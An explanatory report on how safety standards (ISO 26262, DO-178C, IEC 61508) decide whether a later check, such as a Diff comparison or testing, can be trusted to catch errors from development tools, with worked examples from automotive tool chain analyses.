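# Tool error detection: when a later check can be trusted to catch a faulty tool

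## Tool errors and the checks that come after them

Tool error detection is the part of safety engineering that deals with catching wrong results from programs used to build and test other software. A compiler translates a brake controller's source code into machine code, a code generator may have produced that source code from a diagram, a test tool runs the result and reports what passed, and an archiver packs the files for release. A bug in any of these programs can cause a dangerous defect in the car. Engineers can respond by showing that the tool is correct for the job in hand, or by showing that a later step, such as a review, a test, a comparison or a proof check, would catch its errors. Relying on a later step is often cheaper, but it is easy to get wrong because a step that catches one kind of error may miss another kind every time.

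People who train machine-learning models face the same choice, because their training frameworks are tools too. People who use language models to write or check software also face it.

Roberto Bagnara's slides *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel.* list standards for safety-critical software in railways, aircraft, European space projects, medical devices, cars and industry in general. He points out that developers in all these fields have to rely on tools because the work is too complex without them. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades each tool by whether its errors could matter and by how likely the surrounding process is to prevent or catch them.

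### Two ways a tool can do harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines development tools as the software and hardware that help developers in the development process, and adds that some faults enter a system because these tools were faulty. The definition covers version control, requirements databases and build scripts as well as compilers. Aviation used to define the term more narrowly, because DO-178B, the 1992 standard for airborne software, put "development" and "verification" tools in separate categories. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, replaced both categories with a set of criteria and qualification levels, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

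The old categories did reflect a real difference in how tools cause harm. Nuclear regulators from several countries, in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Generic Common Position DICWG No2* (2013), warn that design tools may introduce faults by producing corrupted outputs, while verification tools may fail to reveal certain faults. An *injected* defect is one the tool itself put into the product. A *hidden* defect came from somewhere else, such as a programmer's mistake, and the tool should have reported it but did not.

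Sorting tools into makers and checkers is difficult because the same tool can both introduce defects and hide them. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, give the example of a compiler used in testing. If the compiler mistranslates the product's source code, it introduces a defect, but the test run compares the product's outputs with reference values and will very likely expose it. The same compiler also translates the test application, which is the extra code that feeds inputs to the product and collects and compares the results. If the compiler mistranslates that code, a defective product may pass its tests. A test tool can also hide defects by overstating coverage, the measure of how much of the product's code the tests exercised, because the testers may then never notice that some code went untested.

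It makes more sense to assess each use of a tool than the tool as a whole. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (2012), Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch ask two questions about each use. Could the tool introduce a safety-relevant defect into the product? Could it fail to detect such a defect already there? Engineers can stop worrying about a use only if both answers are "no".

### Fault, error and failure

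Engineers use "bug" and "error" for several different things, and the differences matter when someone claims that a check will "catch the error". The precise terms go back to Laprie (1992), in *Dependability*. In the later version by Avižienis and colleagues, a *failure* is the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or judged cause, of an error. A fault doesn't always lead to a failure. It can lie dormant for years, or the error it causes can disappear harmlessly, for instance when the program overwrites a wrong value before anything reads it.

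Wildmoser and colleagues apply this to tools. They define a tool fault as a defect in the tool's code or design, a tool error as an unexpected internal state while the tool runs, and a tool failure as an unexpected output. Their example is a version of a zip program that corrupts files larger than 4 gigabytes when the user chooses the compression method "Ultra". Suppose the fault is that the programmer gave a length counter too few bits. It has no effect as long as users pack only small files. When someone packs a 5-gigabyte file, the counter wraps round to a small number, which is the error, and the program produces an archive with a damaged file in it, which is the failure. The damaged file is then a fault in the product, and it too may lie dormant until something reads it.

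This three-way split is useful to somebody debugging the zip program, but less useful to somebody who only runs it, since they see the archive and never the counter. Slotosch and colleagues therefore use "tool error" for both the wrong internal state and the wrong output, which is also closer to the wording of ISO 26262. This report simplifies the terms further. A *tool fault* is a defect in the tool's own code or design. A *tool error* is a wrong output, or the tool's failure to report a defect it should have found. This report has no term for what happens inside the tool between the two. A *potential* tool error is a kind of error that a tool of this type could make, such as "file content corrupted", whether or not anyone has seen it happen.

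Readers who go on to the standards are likely to find terms used differently there. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a 2015 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin quotes a correspondent's remark that two key aerospace standards for system and safety assessment, ARP4754A and ARP4761, use terms inconsistent with Laprie's.

### Checks and restrictions

Users can usually do little about a tool fault. As Slotosch and colleagues observe, addressing one requires work on the tool's code or the process that produced it, and both normally belong to a vendor. But users can act on the errors in two ways. A *check* detects an error after it has occurred, for example by inspecting the tool's output. A *restriction* prevents the error from occurring, for example by limiting the tool's inputs or the functions people use. With the faulty zip program, a rule against the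 "Ultra" method is a restriction, and unpacking the archive to inspect its contents is a check.

The restriction takes little effort, but whoever writes it has to know or guess what triggers the fault. A check can be written without that knowledge. Wildmoser and colleagues found this in their own analysis, where they had listed file corruption separately for reading, transforming and writing. The distinction didn't matter because one comparison of the files detects all three. Much of the appeal of detection is that a good check works against faults that nobody has found yet.

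The main example is a small set of tools for packaging a release. Zip packs a tree of product files into an archive and can also unpack it. Diff compares files, and Ls lists them with their properties. An error in Zip could introduce a defect into the product files, so the release engineer unpacks the archive and uses Diff to compare the unpacked tree with the original. If Zip has corrupted the content of a file, Diff reports the difference.

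Diff is a good check, but it compares only the content of files, not their permissions or dates. It would not detect that a program in one of the two trees had lost its permission to run. Wildmoser and colleagues assign errors in file properties to a separate check, which compares the detailed listings from Ls.

A worse gap is that the comparison cannot detect a wrong file in the original tree. If a developer left last month's version of a file there, Zip will pack and unpack it correctly, and Diff will find two identical copies. Repeating the comparison or running it more carefully will not help, because it only checks that the unpacked files match the originals. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to compare the original tree with something else, such as the list of file versions approved for release.

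Zip also does both the packing and the unpacking here. If a fault made Zip write archives in a slightly wrong format that it could still read, the trees would match in the engineer's office, but a customer with a different unpacking program might get damaged files. The comparison doesn't cover what happens to the archive afterwards, on its way to a server or a production line.

The check has to receive something that came from the tool, and an engineer can test this requirement mechanically. Wildmoser and colleagues built software for analysing sets of tools, and it rejects any pairing of an error with a check unless data flows from the tool that might err to the tool that does the checking. If a script ran Diff on the original tree and a backup of the original tree, Diff would report no differences every time, whether or not Zip had worked. Data flow is only a minimum requirement, since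 the stale-file case also meets it.

### Misses and false alarms

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways a check can fail, which this report calls false alarms and misses. A *false alarm* flags a correct output, and a *miss* passes a wrong one. The comparison of listings is a likely source of false alarms, because unpacking an archive under another user's account can change the recorded owner of every file even when nothing is wrong with the archive. A false alarm wastes an afternoon of somebody's time, while a miss lets the defect through and leaves a record stating that the check passed. False alarms can also lead to misses if engineers get used to approving long lists of differences and overlook the one that matters.

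The *detection probability* of a check is the chance that it flags an output, given that the output contains an error of a stated kind. The kind matters because the same check can catch one kind of error and miss another. For corrupted content, the detection probability of the Diff comparison should be close to one, barring a fault in Diff or a mistake in how somebody ran it. For a stale file in the original tree, it is zero. Calling the check "99% effective" therefore means very little without the kind of error. The detection probability is also different from the chance that an output which passed is correct, which depends on how often the tool goes wrong as well. If a tool is very reliable, the outputs that pass a weak check will be mostly good, even though the check contributes almost nothing.

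### Two routes to confidence

In *Guidance for Evaluation of the Application of IEEE Std 7-4.3.2* (2015), a draft revision of instructions for its own reviewers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeats a recommendation from the 2003 edition of an engineering standard for computers in nuclear safety systems. The standard recommends that developers confirm a tool's suitability in one or both of two ways. They can run a validation programme that gives confidence that the tool's necessary features work as required, or they can use the tool in such a way that verification and validation, meaning the project's own reviews and tests, will detect defects that the tool misses. The NRC has since endorsed the 2016 edition of the standard with some exceptions and clarifications.

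Trusting the tool requires evidence about it: tests of the features the project relies on, a list of known problems, and perhaps records of how the vendor developed it. Safety engineers call gathering this evidence *tool qualification*. The evidence holds for a particular version used in a particular way. In its account of DO-178C, the FAA notes that changing a code generator, or just its options, may change the generated code, so developers have to analyse the impact.

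To trust detection, engineers need evidence about the process around the tool. They need a list of the errors the tool could make, a check for each error that receives the tool's output, some reason to believe that the check flags that kind of error, and assurance that people carry it out on every release. They do not need to know how the tool works internally, and a new version does not necessarily invalidate the argument, provided it introduces no new kinds of error. However, release engineers who rely on Diff must also trust Diff, because its errors could hide a defect. Relying on Diff is usually still worthwhile, since a corrupted file is now released only if Zip corrupts it and Diff misses the corruption. How much this helps depends on whether the two programs share a weakness.

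The NRC places the burden of proof on the developers. If they cannot demonstrate that their verification will detect the defects a tool introduces or overlooks, the tool itself should have been designed as safety-related software, with all the regulatory requirements this brings. The NRC gives no partial credit in that passage for a check that has not been shown to detect those defects.

In practice, projects combine tool qualification with later checks on the tools' output. Some errors, such as a wrong coverage figure, have no natural later check, since normally nobody computes the figure twice. Slotosch and colleagues suggest a validation run with a different coverage tool and a different compiler at least once before release. Such checks take time, and a team that has qualified its tools can drop some of them. But vendors' qualification kits sometimes come with their own checks and restrictions,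 such as limits on the range of inputs, so using a kit does not always remove the extra process work. Slotosch and colleagues think the balance between the two approaches depends on the number and size of a tool's uses and differs between companies.

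## How safety standards grade the chance of detection

A team that relies on later checks must convince an assessor that they are good enough, and how much they count depends on the standard. ISO 26262 grades confidence in detection. In aviation, developers can avoid qualifying a tool by verifying its output, but partial verification normally doesn't count. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assessment starts with the kind of tool and covers later checks only afterwards.

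### Tool impact, tool error detection and tool confidence

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) is the current edition of the relevant part of ISO 26262. Clause 11, on confidence in the use of software tools, requires the user to evaluate each tool by analysis, then qualify it if the evaluation shows this is needed. The standard specifies what the evaluation report must contain but largely lets the company choose the method.

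The analysis starts with *tool impact* (TI), which is whether a tool error could put a safety defect into the product or hide one. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, engineers select TI1 when they can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise. Slotosch and colleagues add that the result is also TI2 if nobody can answer the question. A good argument for TI1 would be that no data flows from the tool to the safety-related parts of the product and that nobody uses the tool for verification. A program for drawing the project's schedule would probably qualify for TI1, but few engineering tools do. An article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering puts most tools at TI2, and Siemens expects the same for many uses of chip-design software.

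For a TI2 use, engineers then grade *tool error detection* (TD). They select TD1 if they have a high degree of confidence that the process will prevent or detect a malfunction and the wrong output it causes, TD2 if they have a medium degree of confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Because prevention counts too, a restriction on how people use the tool can improve the grade just as a check can. TI and TD together give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

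| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Does the tool need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

The definitions of "high" and "medium" contain no numbers. Slides by TÜV SÜD, a company that certifies tools, also describe the levels only in words, with "high degree of detection" for TD1, "medium degree of detection" for TD2 and "detection by coincidence" for TD3. A team therefore can't work out TD from a detection probability, even if it has measured one. One assessor might accept a check that catches 95% of a certain kind of error as TD1, while another might insist on TD2. They would have to settle the matter by looking at the team's reasons, so the analysis software that Slotosch and colleagues built flags any claim of a high chance of detection without a written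 explanation.

### What TD3 and TCL1 mean

People often read TD3 as "low". *Tool qualification*, from the software vendor itemis, describes it as the case where detection is "unlikely". Semiconductor Engineering finds this reading in many papers and marketing texts and objects to it, because TD3 only means that neither TD1 nor TD2 applies. Nobody has to measure anything to select TD3, and it covers both uses with no checks and uses with excellent checks that nobody has yet argued for. A list of TD3 grades is therefore poor evidence that errors are getting through. TD1 needs arguments and evidence, such as a redundant tool or labour-intensive reviews of the tool's results.

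TCL1 is also easy to mistake for a mark of quality. An article in Semiconductor Engineering criticises people who call it the highest confidence level, and argues that it is the lowest level of confidence that a user *needs* to have in the tool. The tool can be fairly bad if the surrounding process will catch its errors. The article isn't impartial, since it ends by directing readers to the chip-verification company OneSpin for qualification kits, and it criticises rivals who claim TCL1 for tool chains from a single vendor. But its point about TCL1 follows from the table. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a vendor's analysis of its own testing tool, describes TCL1 as meaning that the tool has "no impact on product quality". That is true of TI1 uses, but the same analysis lists several errors with TI2 and TCL1.

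When TCL1 rests on TD1, the user has to carry out the checks and follow the restrictions on every release. If a team gets TCL1 for its compiler by promising to run a full set of tests on all compiled code, then skips the tests for a late fix, the grade no longer holds for that release, even though the compiler and the paperwork are unchanged. Clause 11 has a subclause on keeping a tool's use in line with its evaluation criteria or its qualification.

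The validity of a "predetermined" TCL matters to anyone who buys a tool with a safety certificate. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the certifier may review documents and other artifacts for a TCL1 claim. For other levels, it may go much deeper, examining the vendor's development process and test infrastructure or even inspecting the factory. A buyer who sees TCL1 on a certificate still has to find out which checks the certifier assumed the buyer would perform.

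### A grade for each use

TI, TD and TCL apply to a particular use of a tool. Reactive Systems, for example, analysed several uses of its product Reactis, which executes models and C code to test them. In back-to-back testing, Reactis compares outputs, and a difference that it fails to report gets TD3, so this use requires TCL3. When engineers use Reactis only for walkthroughs and inspections of a model, every error on the vendor's list gets TD2, so this use requires TCL2. The impact rating of the same error can also change with the use. If Reactis wrongly reports that the tests have not covered some part of the code, the vendor rates the error TI1 in back-to-back testing but TI2 in coverage measurement. These are the vendor's own judgements, though its conclusion that Reactis generally needs TCL3 does not favour its product.

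Adding checks and restrictions to the development process can also improve a tool's grade, even if the tool itself doesn't change. Slotosch and colleagues evaluated a chain of 37 tools for developing automotive software. They graded each potential error and gave each tool the worst grade among its errors. Under the existing process, 11 tools were graded TCL2 or TCL3. The company then added checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, and ten of the 11 improved to TCL1.

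If a use stays at TCL2 or TCL3, the team has four qualification methods to choose from:

- increased confidence from use, meaning a documented record of earlier use
- evaluation of the process by which the vendor developed the tool
- validation of the tool, mainly by testing it
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

The method the standard recommends most strongly depends on the TCL and on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most stringent. The table above does not use the ASIL, so a code generator can have the same TCL in a brake controller as in a less critical system, but the brake controller's developers will need stronger evidence to qualify it.

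A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027 at the earliest and listed machine learning among the topics. The draft of the new Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), has a twelve-week ballot starting on 14 October 2026. Its published scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools but gives no details about the grades or the table.

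### When aviation developers have to qualify a tool

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, breaks the developers' work into objectives, such as making the source code conform to the project's coding standards. Developers who show that they have met an objective get "certification credit" for it. Under Section 12.2, they have to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts this as one way of satisfying the aviation regulator, though not the only one.

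*Tool Qualification Impacts* (FTP1055, 2020) explains the rule in more detail. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE (the organisations behind DO-178C), wrote it to address a concern among developers of unmanned aircraft that tool qualification limits their choice of tools and holds back innovation. Every page has a warning that the text is not guidance, and the paper states that it is not the official policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any regulator. It is therefore useful for understanding the rules, but an applicant could not rely on it in a dispute with a regulator.

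According to the paper, a tool needs no qualification if developers don't use it to show compliance with any objective. A tool that could introduce an error into the software, such as a code generator, needs no qualification if somebody verifies its outputs independently of the tool. A tool that can only fail to detect errors needs no qualification if somebody independently verifies its output and also confirms the activity it replaced. Developers must qualify the tool in all other cases.

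The condition is hard to meet for tools that look for errors. Suppose a program checks source code against coding rules and reports no violations. To verify this report, somebody has to look for violations in the same code by other means, so the program saves very little work. Verifying generated source code also takes effort, but a reviewer can inspect the code itself.

Compilers usually go unqualified under the same rule. A compiler can introduce defects, but the project tests the application anyway, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software counts this system and software testing as verification of the compiler's output. The protection this gives depends on the tests, which will miss a mistranslation that affects only untested inputs.

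The qualification requirement can extend to the tools used to build or test another tool. For example, the compiler and test programs used to develop a code generator could also be faulty. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that DO-330 applies the same criterion to these programs, so they need qualification only if nobody verifies their output. If a tool has the lowest qualification level, the programs used to build or test it need no qualification.

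### Which aviation level applies

DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Readers who come from ISO 26262 have to be careful here, because TCL1 requires no qualification and TQL-1 requires the most. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is, from level A for the most critical down to D, and on which of three criteria describes the use of the tool. EASA's guidance sets out the combinations:

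| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: the tool could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: the tool could miss an error, and developers use its results to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, and developers claim credit only for what it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

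Criteria 2 and 3 can apply to the same tool, depending on how it is used. Suppose a team uses an analyser to show that no calculation in the source code can overflow. Criterion 3 applies if the team claims credit only for that, but criterion 2 applies if it also drops some tests because the analyser found no problems. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which he calls filters, and that using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them. For software at levels A and B, the team then needs more evidence about the tool.

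The levels differ greatly in the effort they require. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, and says most tools are TQL-5. At that level, developers treat the tool as a black box and need no records of how its vendor built it. As Pothon points out, they must still analyse the tool's known problems, and this can be awkward without the vendor's help.

Under FTP1055, a tool does not need to be qualified if its output is verified. If it does need qualification, the table sets the level, and a later check that catches some of the tool's errors does not normally lower it. Slotosch and colleagues are describing this second step when they write that the aviation classification does not depend on whether the process could detect or avoid a tool's errors elsewhere. A car developer with such a check, however, might argue for TD2 and get TCL2 instead of TCL3.

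Developers have some room to negotiate a lower TQL, though. An FAQ answer in an appendix to DO-330 discusses this and, according to Pothon, takes into account how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities would have been to detect the same errors. The second factor is very close to TD. The developers have to coordinate closely with the certification authorities and document the proposed level in their certification plan. The answer replaced a note in DO-178B that had been difficult to apply, and Pothon wasn't sure that the new text would work any better. The FAQ answers don't count as guidance either.

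Pothon also describes how developers could use experience to drop checks. They first qualify a tool at TQL-5 under criterion 3 and keep all their other verification activities. If their records later show that some of these activities never find errors, they can propose removing them and qualify the tool at TQL-4 under criterion 2. This is reasonable if the tool catches every error first, but an activity may also find nothing because it is bad at finding errors. The developers would need to rule that out, for instance by planting errors to see whether the activity finds them.

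### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission and applies across industries. The second edition of its software part, IEC (2010), covers support tools such as design tools, language translators, testing and debugging tools, and configuration management tools. It has three classes for *off-line* support tools, which are tools that cannot directly influence the safety system while it runs:

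- A T1 tool produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A text editor is an example.
- A T2 tool supports testing or verification. It could fail to reveal a defect but could not create one in the executable code. Programs that measure test coverage belong here.
- A T3 tool produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, as a compiler does.

IEC 61508 classifies tools by whether they can hide defects or inject them, regardless of any later checks. A compiler is T3 however thoroughly its users test the compiled program. Slotosch and colleagues are right that the standard classifies each tool in isolation.

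They also go too far in claiming that T3 tools cannot avoid qualification. The 2010 edition does require evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, which can come from a combination of successful earlier use and validation of the tool. But if that evidence is not available, the standard allows developers to rely instead on effective measures to control failures of the finished system that result from the tool's faults. They could, for example, generate redundant code in diverse ways so that the system can detect and control a failure that a translator introduced. This alternative is expensive, and routine testing may not be enough to satisfy it. Later checks also have a more ordinary role, since developers have to assess how any T2 or T3 tool could fail and take measures against the failures they identify.

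Some of the confusion comes from the word "qualification", which in aviation means the process of getting credit for a tool in a specific airborne system. FTP1055 warns that IEC 61508 instead uses the word for a level of quality that a tool must have before use. Saying that T3 tools need evidence of quality before use is much closer to the truth than saying they must go through something like DO-330.

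The IEC is preparing a third edition of the standard. It lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 2, which covers the safety-related systems themselves, and includes a new reference to off-line support tools among the changes to that part. The description of T3 tools above follows the 2010 edition.

### One code generator under three schemes

Two projects might use the same code generator, which turns control diagrams into C source code, to build the most critical kind of software. In one project, engineers review all the generated code against the diagrams and then test the compiled program. In the other, they skip the review and rely on the tests.

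| Scheme | Review and tests | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2. With good evidence for the checks, TD1 and therefore TCL1, so no qualification | TI2. TD depends on the case for the tests, and without a case it is TD3, which gives TCL3 |
| DO-178C, level A | No qualification if the review and tests verify the output independently of the generator | Criterion 1, TQL-1, with 76 objectives |
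| IEC 61508 | T3, with evidence of conformance or measures to control failures | T3, with the same requirements |

Under ISO 26262, the project without reviews can still try to improve its grade by simulating the diagrams, comparing the results with those of the compiled program, and arguing that this catches most translation errors. The generator then needs qualification at TCL2 if the assessor accepts medium confidence, and no qualification if the assessor accepts high confidence.

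In aviation, testing the compiled program is enough to spare the compiler from qualification, but not the code generator. This is because DO-178C also has objectives for the source code, which is the generator's output. Testing the compiled program does not show, for example, that the source code conforms to the coding standards. Somebody has to establish this by examining the code, or the developers have to qualify the generator and claim credit for what it does.

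Engineers who use a qualified generator still have checks to do. Pothon lists the source-code objectives for which they may claim credit, and notes that they can analyse worst-case execution time and stack usage only after the generator has produced the code. They also have to confirm that they ran the generator on the complete set of input files. Qualification gives confidence only in the translation from diagram to code, so they still have to verify the diagram, since even a perfect generator would carry its errors into the code.

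## Matching each possible tool error to a check

Slotosch et al. and Wildmoser et al. describe a method for reaching a TD grade, developed at Validas, a Munich company that sells this kind of analysis. An analyst lists what could go wrong in each use of each tool, looks for a later step that would catch each error, and grades that step. A short calculation then gives the tool's level. Most of the work and uncertainty is in listing the errors and grading the checks.

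### Mapping the tool chain

The analyst first lists the project's tools, including version control and the small helper scripts that connect other programs. The analyst then studies the development process and interviews the people who run each tool to find out who uses it, when, how and for what purpose. For each use, the analyst records which files the tool reads, writes or changes. Because one tool's output is often another tool's input, these records together show how data moves through the project.

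The analyst then grades the tool impact of each use, gives reasons, and sets aside the TI1 uses. For the rest, the analyst lists potential errors and assigns checks and restrictions to them. Other tools in the chain often already provide these checks and restrictions. Diff therefore appears on the map twice, as a check on Zip and as a tool with potential errors of its own.

A real chain can have dozens of tools and hundreds of uses, errors and checks, so Validas wrote a program called the Tool Chain Analyzer to track them. It flags errors without checks, uses without errors and files that no tool uses. Analysts can mark a check as an assumption, which helps reviewers tell proposed checks from those the project already carries out. They can also switch off a tool to see how the other tools' grades change. This is useful because one comparison may support the grades of several tools, and all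 of them lose that support if somebody drops the comparison to save time.

The program also requires data to flow from a tool use that might go wrong to its check. For restrictions, data must flow the other way, from the restricting use to the one that might go wrong, because an earlier use can prevent errors in a later one only if the later one receives its output. For example, a code generator that writes only simple C could avoid constructs that the compiler translates badly.

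### Two ways to list potential errors

Wildmoser and colleagues compare two ways of listing a tool's possible errors. Their *function-based* strategy starts with what the tool does internally. To pack an archive, Zip goes through the files, loads them, transforms them and writes them. Many tools share such functions, so analysts can keep a catalogue of typical errors for each function. Any tool that goes through a set of files might lose a file or add an unwanted one. The analyst selects the functions involved in a particular use of the tool, collects their errors, merges the ones that overlap and works out how each would affect the output.

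In the *artifact-based* strategy, the analyst starts with the files the tool produces and ignores the tool's internals. The technique comes from HAZOP, a form of hazard analysis that combines guide words with the parts of a system. The analyst draws a table with the parts of the output along the top and guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" down the side, then considers what each combination could mean. If an entry is too vague to match with a check, the analyst splits it. For example, "file corrupted" becomes "file content corrupted" and "file properties corrupted", which need different checks.

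In practice, the function-based strategy took much more work. It produced many near-duplicates. Outsiders also often don't know how a tool's functions depend on each other, so they have to assume that any internal error could corrupt every output, even the log file that might have revealed it. The extra work is useful mainly for tools that turn out to need qualification, because it identifies the functions that most need testing.

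With either strategy, the right level of detail is hard to find. The entry "tool failure" covers everything that could go wrong, but nobody can name a check for it. Broad entries also make it easy to overrate a check. Suppose the list has one entry for "damaged archive", and the analyst assigns the Diff comparison to it. The comparison will catch most damaged archives, but it will miss an archive in a slightly wrong format that Zip can still read. If the analyst grades the entry by its typical case, the high grade will also cover the wrong-format archive, which would go undetected.

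### From checks to a grade

Once each check and restriction has a TD grade, the rest is mechanical:

1. A potential error takes the grade of its best check or restriction.
2. A use takes the grade of its worst-covered error.
3. The TI and TD of the use give its TCL, according to the table in ISO 26262.
4. A tool takes the TCL of its worst use.

Low numbers are better, so the calculation takes the minimum over the checks for an error, then the maximum over the errors and the maximum over the uses. Suppose an analyst grades the checks on packing with Zip as follows:

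| Potential error | Checks | Grade of the error |
|---|---|---|
| File content corrupted | Diff comparison (TD1), trial installation (TD2) | TD1 |
| File lost | Diff comparison (TD1) | TD1 |
| File properties corrupted | Comparison of listings (TD2) | TD2 |

Packing gets TD2 because of the file properties, and since it has tool impact, it requires TCL2. Zip as a whole stays at TCL2 even if every error in unpacking gets TD1. A third check on file content would not change this. To lower the level, the team would have to improve the comparison of listings, perhaps by automating it so that nobody has to read long lists.

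The rules also give teams an incentive to list fewer potential errors, because adding one can never improve a grade and may worsen it. Adding a check can only improve a grade or leave it unchanged. A team that thinks of fewer errors will therefore tend to get better grades. The Tool Chain Analyzer flags a use with no listed errors, but it doesn't flag a use that lists two errors when it should list six. Reviewers would do well to look for missing errors before they argue about the grades of the listed ones.

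### A tool chain for testing

Slotosch and colleagues apply the method to three tools that test product code: a test automation tool, a compiler and an execution platform. The project's goals are to test every requirement and achieve full MC/DC coverage, which requires each part of a compound condition to affect the outcome at least once.

The test automation tool reads the product's source code and a file with test inputs and reference values. It adds instructions that record which parts of the product code run, and it generates the source code of the test application. The compiler translates and links everything. The platform runs the resulting program, for example on an evaluation board, and sends back the verdicts and the coverage data. The test automation tool then writes its report from these results.

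A checksum can reveal damage to the program in the board's flash memory, and the comparison with the reference values covers compiler errors in the product code, which goes into the car. But nothing in the original chain catches a mistranslated test application or a wrong coverage figure. If the analyst therefore gives TD3 to compiler errors in the test application, the compiler needs TCL3, even if its errors in the product code get TD1 because the tests are good at exposing them.

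Some missing checks are easy to add. If somebody might run the compiler with the wrong options, the team can log every compiler call and have a person inspect the log. The validation run with a different compiler and coverage tool checks the test application and the coverage figure, although the two compilers may share components, such as a bought-in parser, and therefore the same errors.

A project may be able to catch coverage tool errors through testing it already does. Suppose it measures MC/DC in two separate rounds of testing on the same code, with a different coverage tool in each. If one tool wrongly counts a path as covered, the other will probably show the gap. Slotosch and colleagues accept this argument only if both rounds have equally strict acceptance criteria, and they want analysts to confirm that the test goals and test design methods also match.

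A later tutorial on the same chain, by Wildmoser (2013), in *Tool Validation*, takes a different approach. The test application uses only a tiny part of C: floating-point variables and expressions, plus calls to functions that take no arguments and return nothing. The team can therefore qualify the compiler for those constructs alone and rely on the tests to catch its errors in the product code, which may use far more of the language. This takes much less work than qualifying the compiler for all of C, but the argument fails if somebody later writes a test application that uses other constructs.

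### The 37-tool study

Slotosch and colleagues used this method on their chain of 37 automotive tools, where extra checks cut the number of tools that needed qualification from 11 to one. They identified 136 uses, from requirements to maintenance, and built the model in four stages. They first listed the tools, files and uses, then added potential errors and possible checks, and the developers who used the tools confirmed, rejected or added entries. The third version contained only checks that the project already carried out, and the final version included the extra ones, such as inspecting log files. They also used the model to identify which functions of the one remaining TCL2 tool needed qualification.

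The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, and two days on average. Zip was simple, whereas a test tool that interacts with a compiler, a coverage tool and an evaluation board took longer. To estimate the savings, Slotosch and colleagues compared their method with a default classification from the literature. The default gave levels for 25 of the 37 tools within an hour and classified 12 of them as needing qualification. At an assumed ten days per tool, qualifying those 12 would take 120 days. Analysing the same 25 tools at two days each and qualifying one would take 60 days.

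This comparison is rough. The default didn't fit the remaining 12 tools, so neither total covers the whole chain. Analysing all 37 tools and qualifying one would take 84 days at the same rates. The ten days are also an assumption, and Slotosch and colleagues note that qualification may take much longer if nobody sells a ready-made kit for the tool, which would favour their method. But the 60 days leave out the time spent carrying out the extra checks, which the company has to keep doing as long as it relies on them.

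Whether checking takes less time than qualifying depends largely on how often the team uses each version of a tool. As Wildmoser points out, a team qualifies a tool once per version but has to perform the checks every time it applies the tool. If qualification takes ten days and the checks take half a day per release, checking takes less time overall until the 20th release with the same version, when the two are equal. Later qualifications may take less time, because the team can reuse its test suite. But a large suite can produce many failures to analyse, and in Validas's experience, analysing a thousand failed tests is harder than generating ten million tests.

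Four of the five people who wrote the study worked at Validas. The fifth, Rafael Zalman, worked at the chip maker Infineon, and Validas' *Tool chain analysis & documentation* quotes him as a customer who says the approach reduced certification work. Validas also earns money from the other route, qualifying tools. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes Slotosch, the company's founder, as saying that comparing two tools is more work and that one qualified tool is usually better, although the best choice depends on the costs. The 2012 figures alone might suggest the opposite. When a team chooses checks, Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* says the tool's safety manual should list every review and verification step the user must perform.

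The study also measured success only in grades. It didn't count how many real tool errors the added checks caught.

### An approach that includes users' mistakes

Joachim Hillebrand and colleagues describe a similar analysis in the 2011 conference proceedings *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, edited by Flammini, Bologna and Vittorini. They developed it on an industrial project with Magna E-Car Systems and relied heavily on interviews with the development teams. They divided the project into workflows, the workflows into working steps, and the steps into uses. In their example, a project has seven workflows, one of which has 15 steps with up to five uses each.

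Some tools are too closely connected to separate. For example, one program might do numerical calculations, a second might use it to model dynamic systems, and a third might generate code from the models, with scripts in the first controlling all three. If the generated code is wrong, it is hard to tell which program caused the error. Hillebrand and colleagues treat such a group as a single "tool compound". This avoids arguments about the source of an error but makes the diagnosis less precise.

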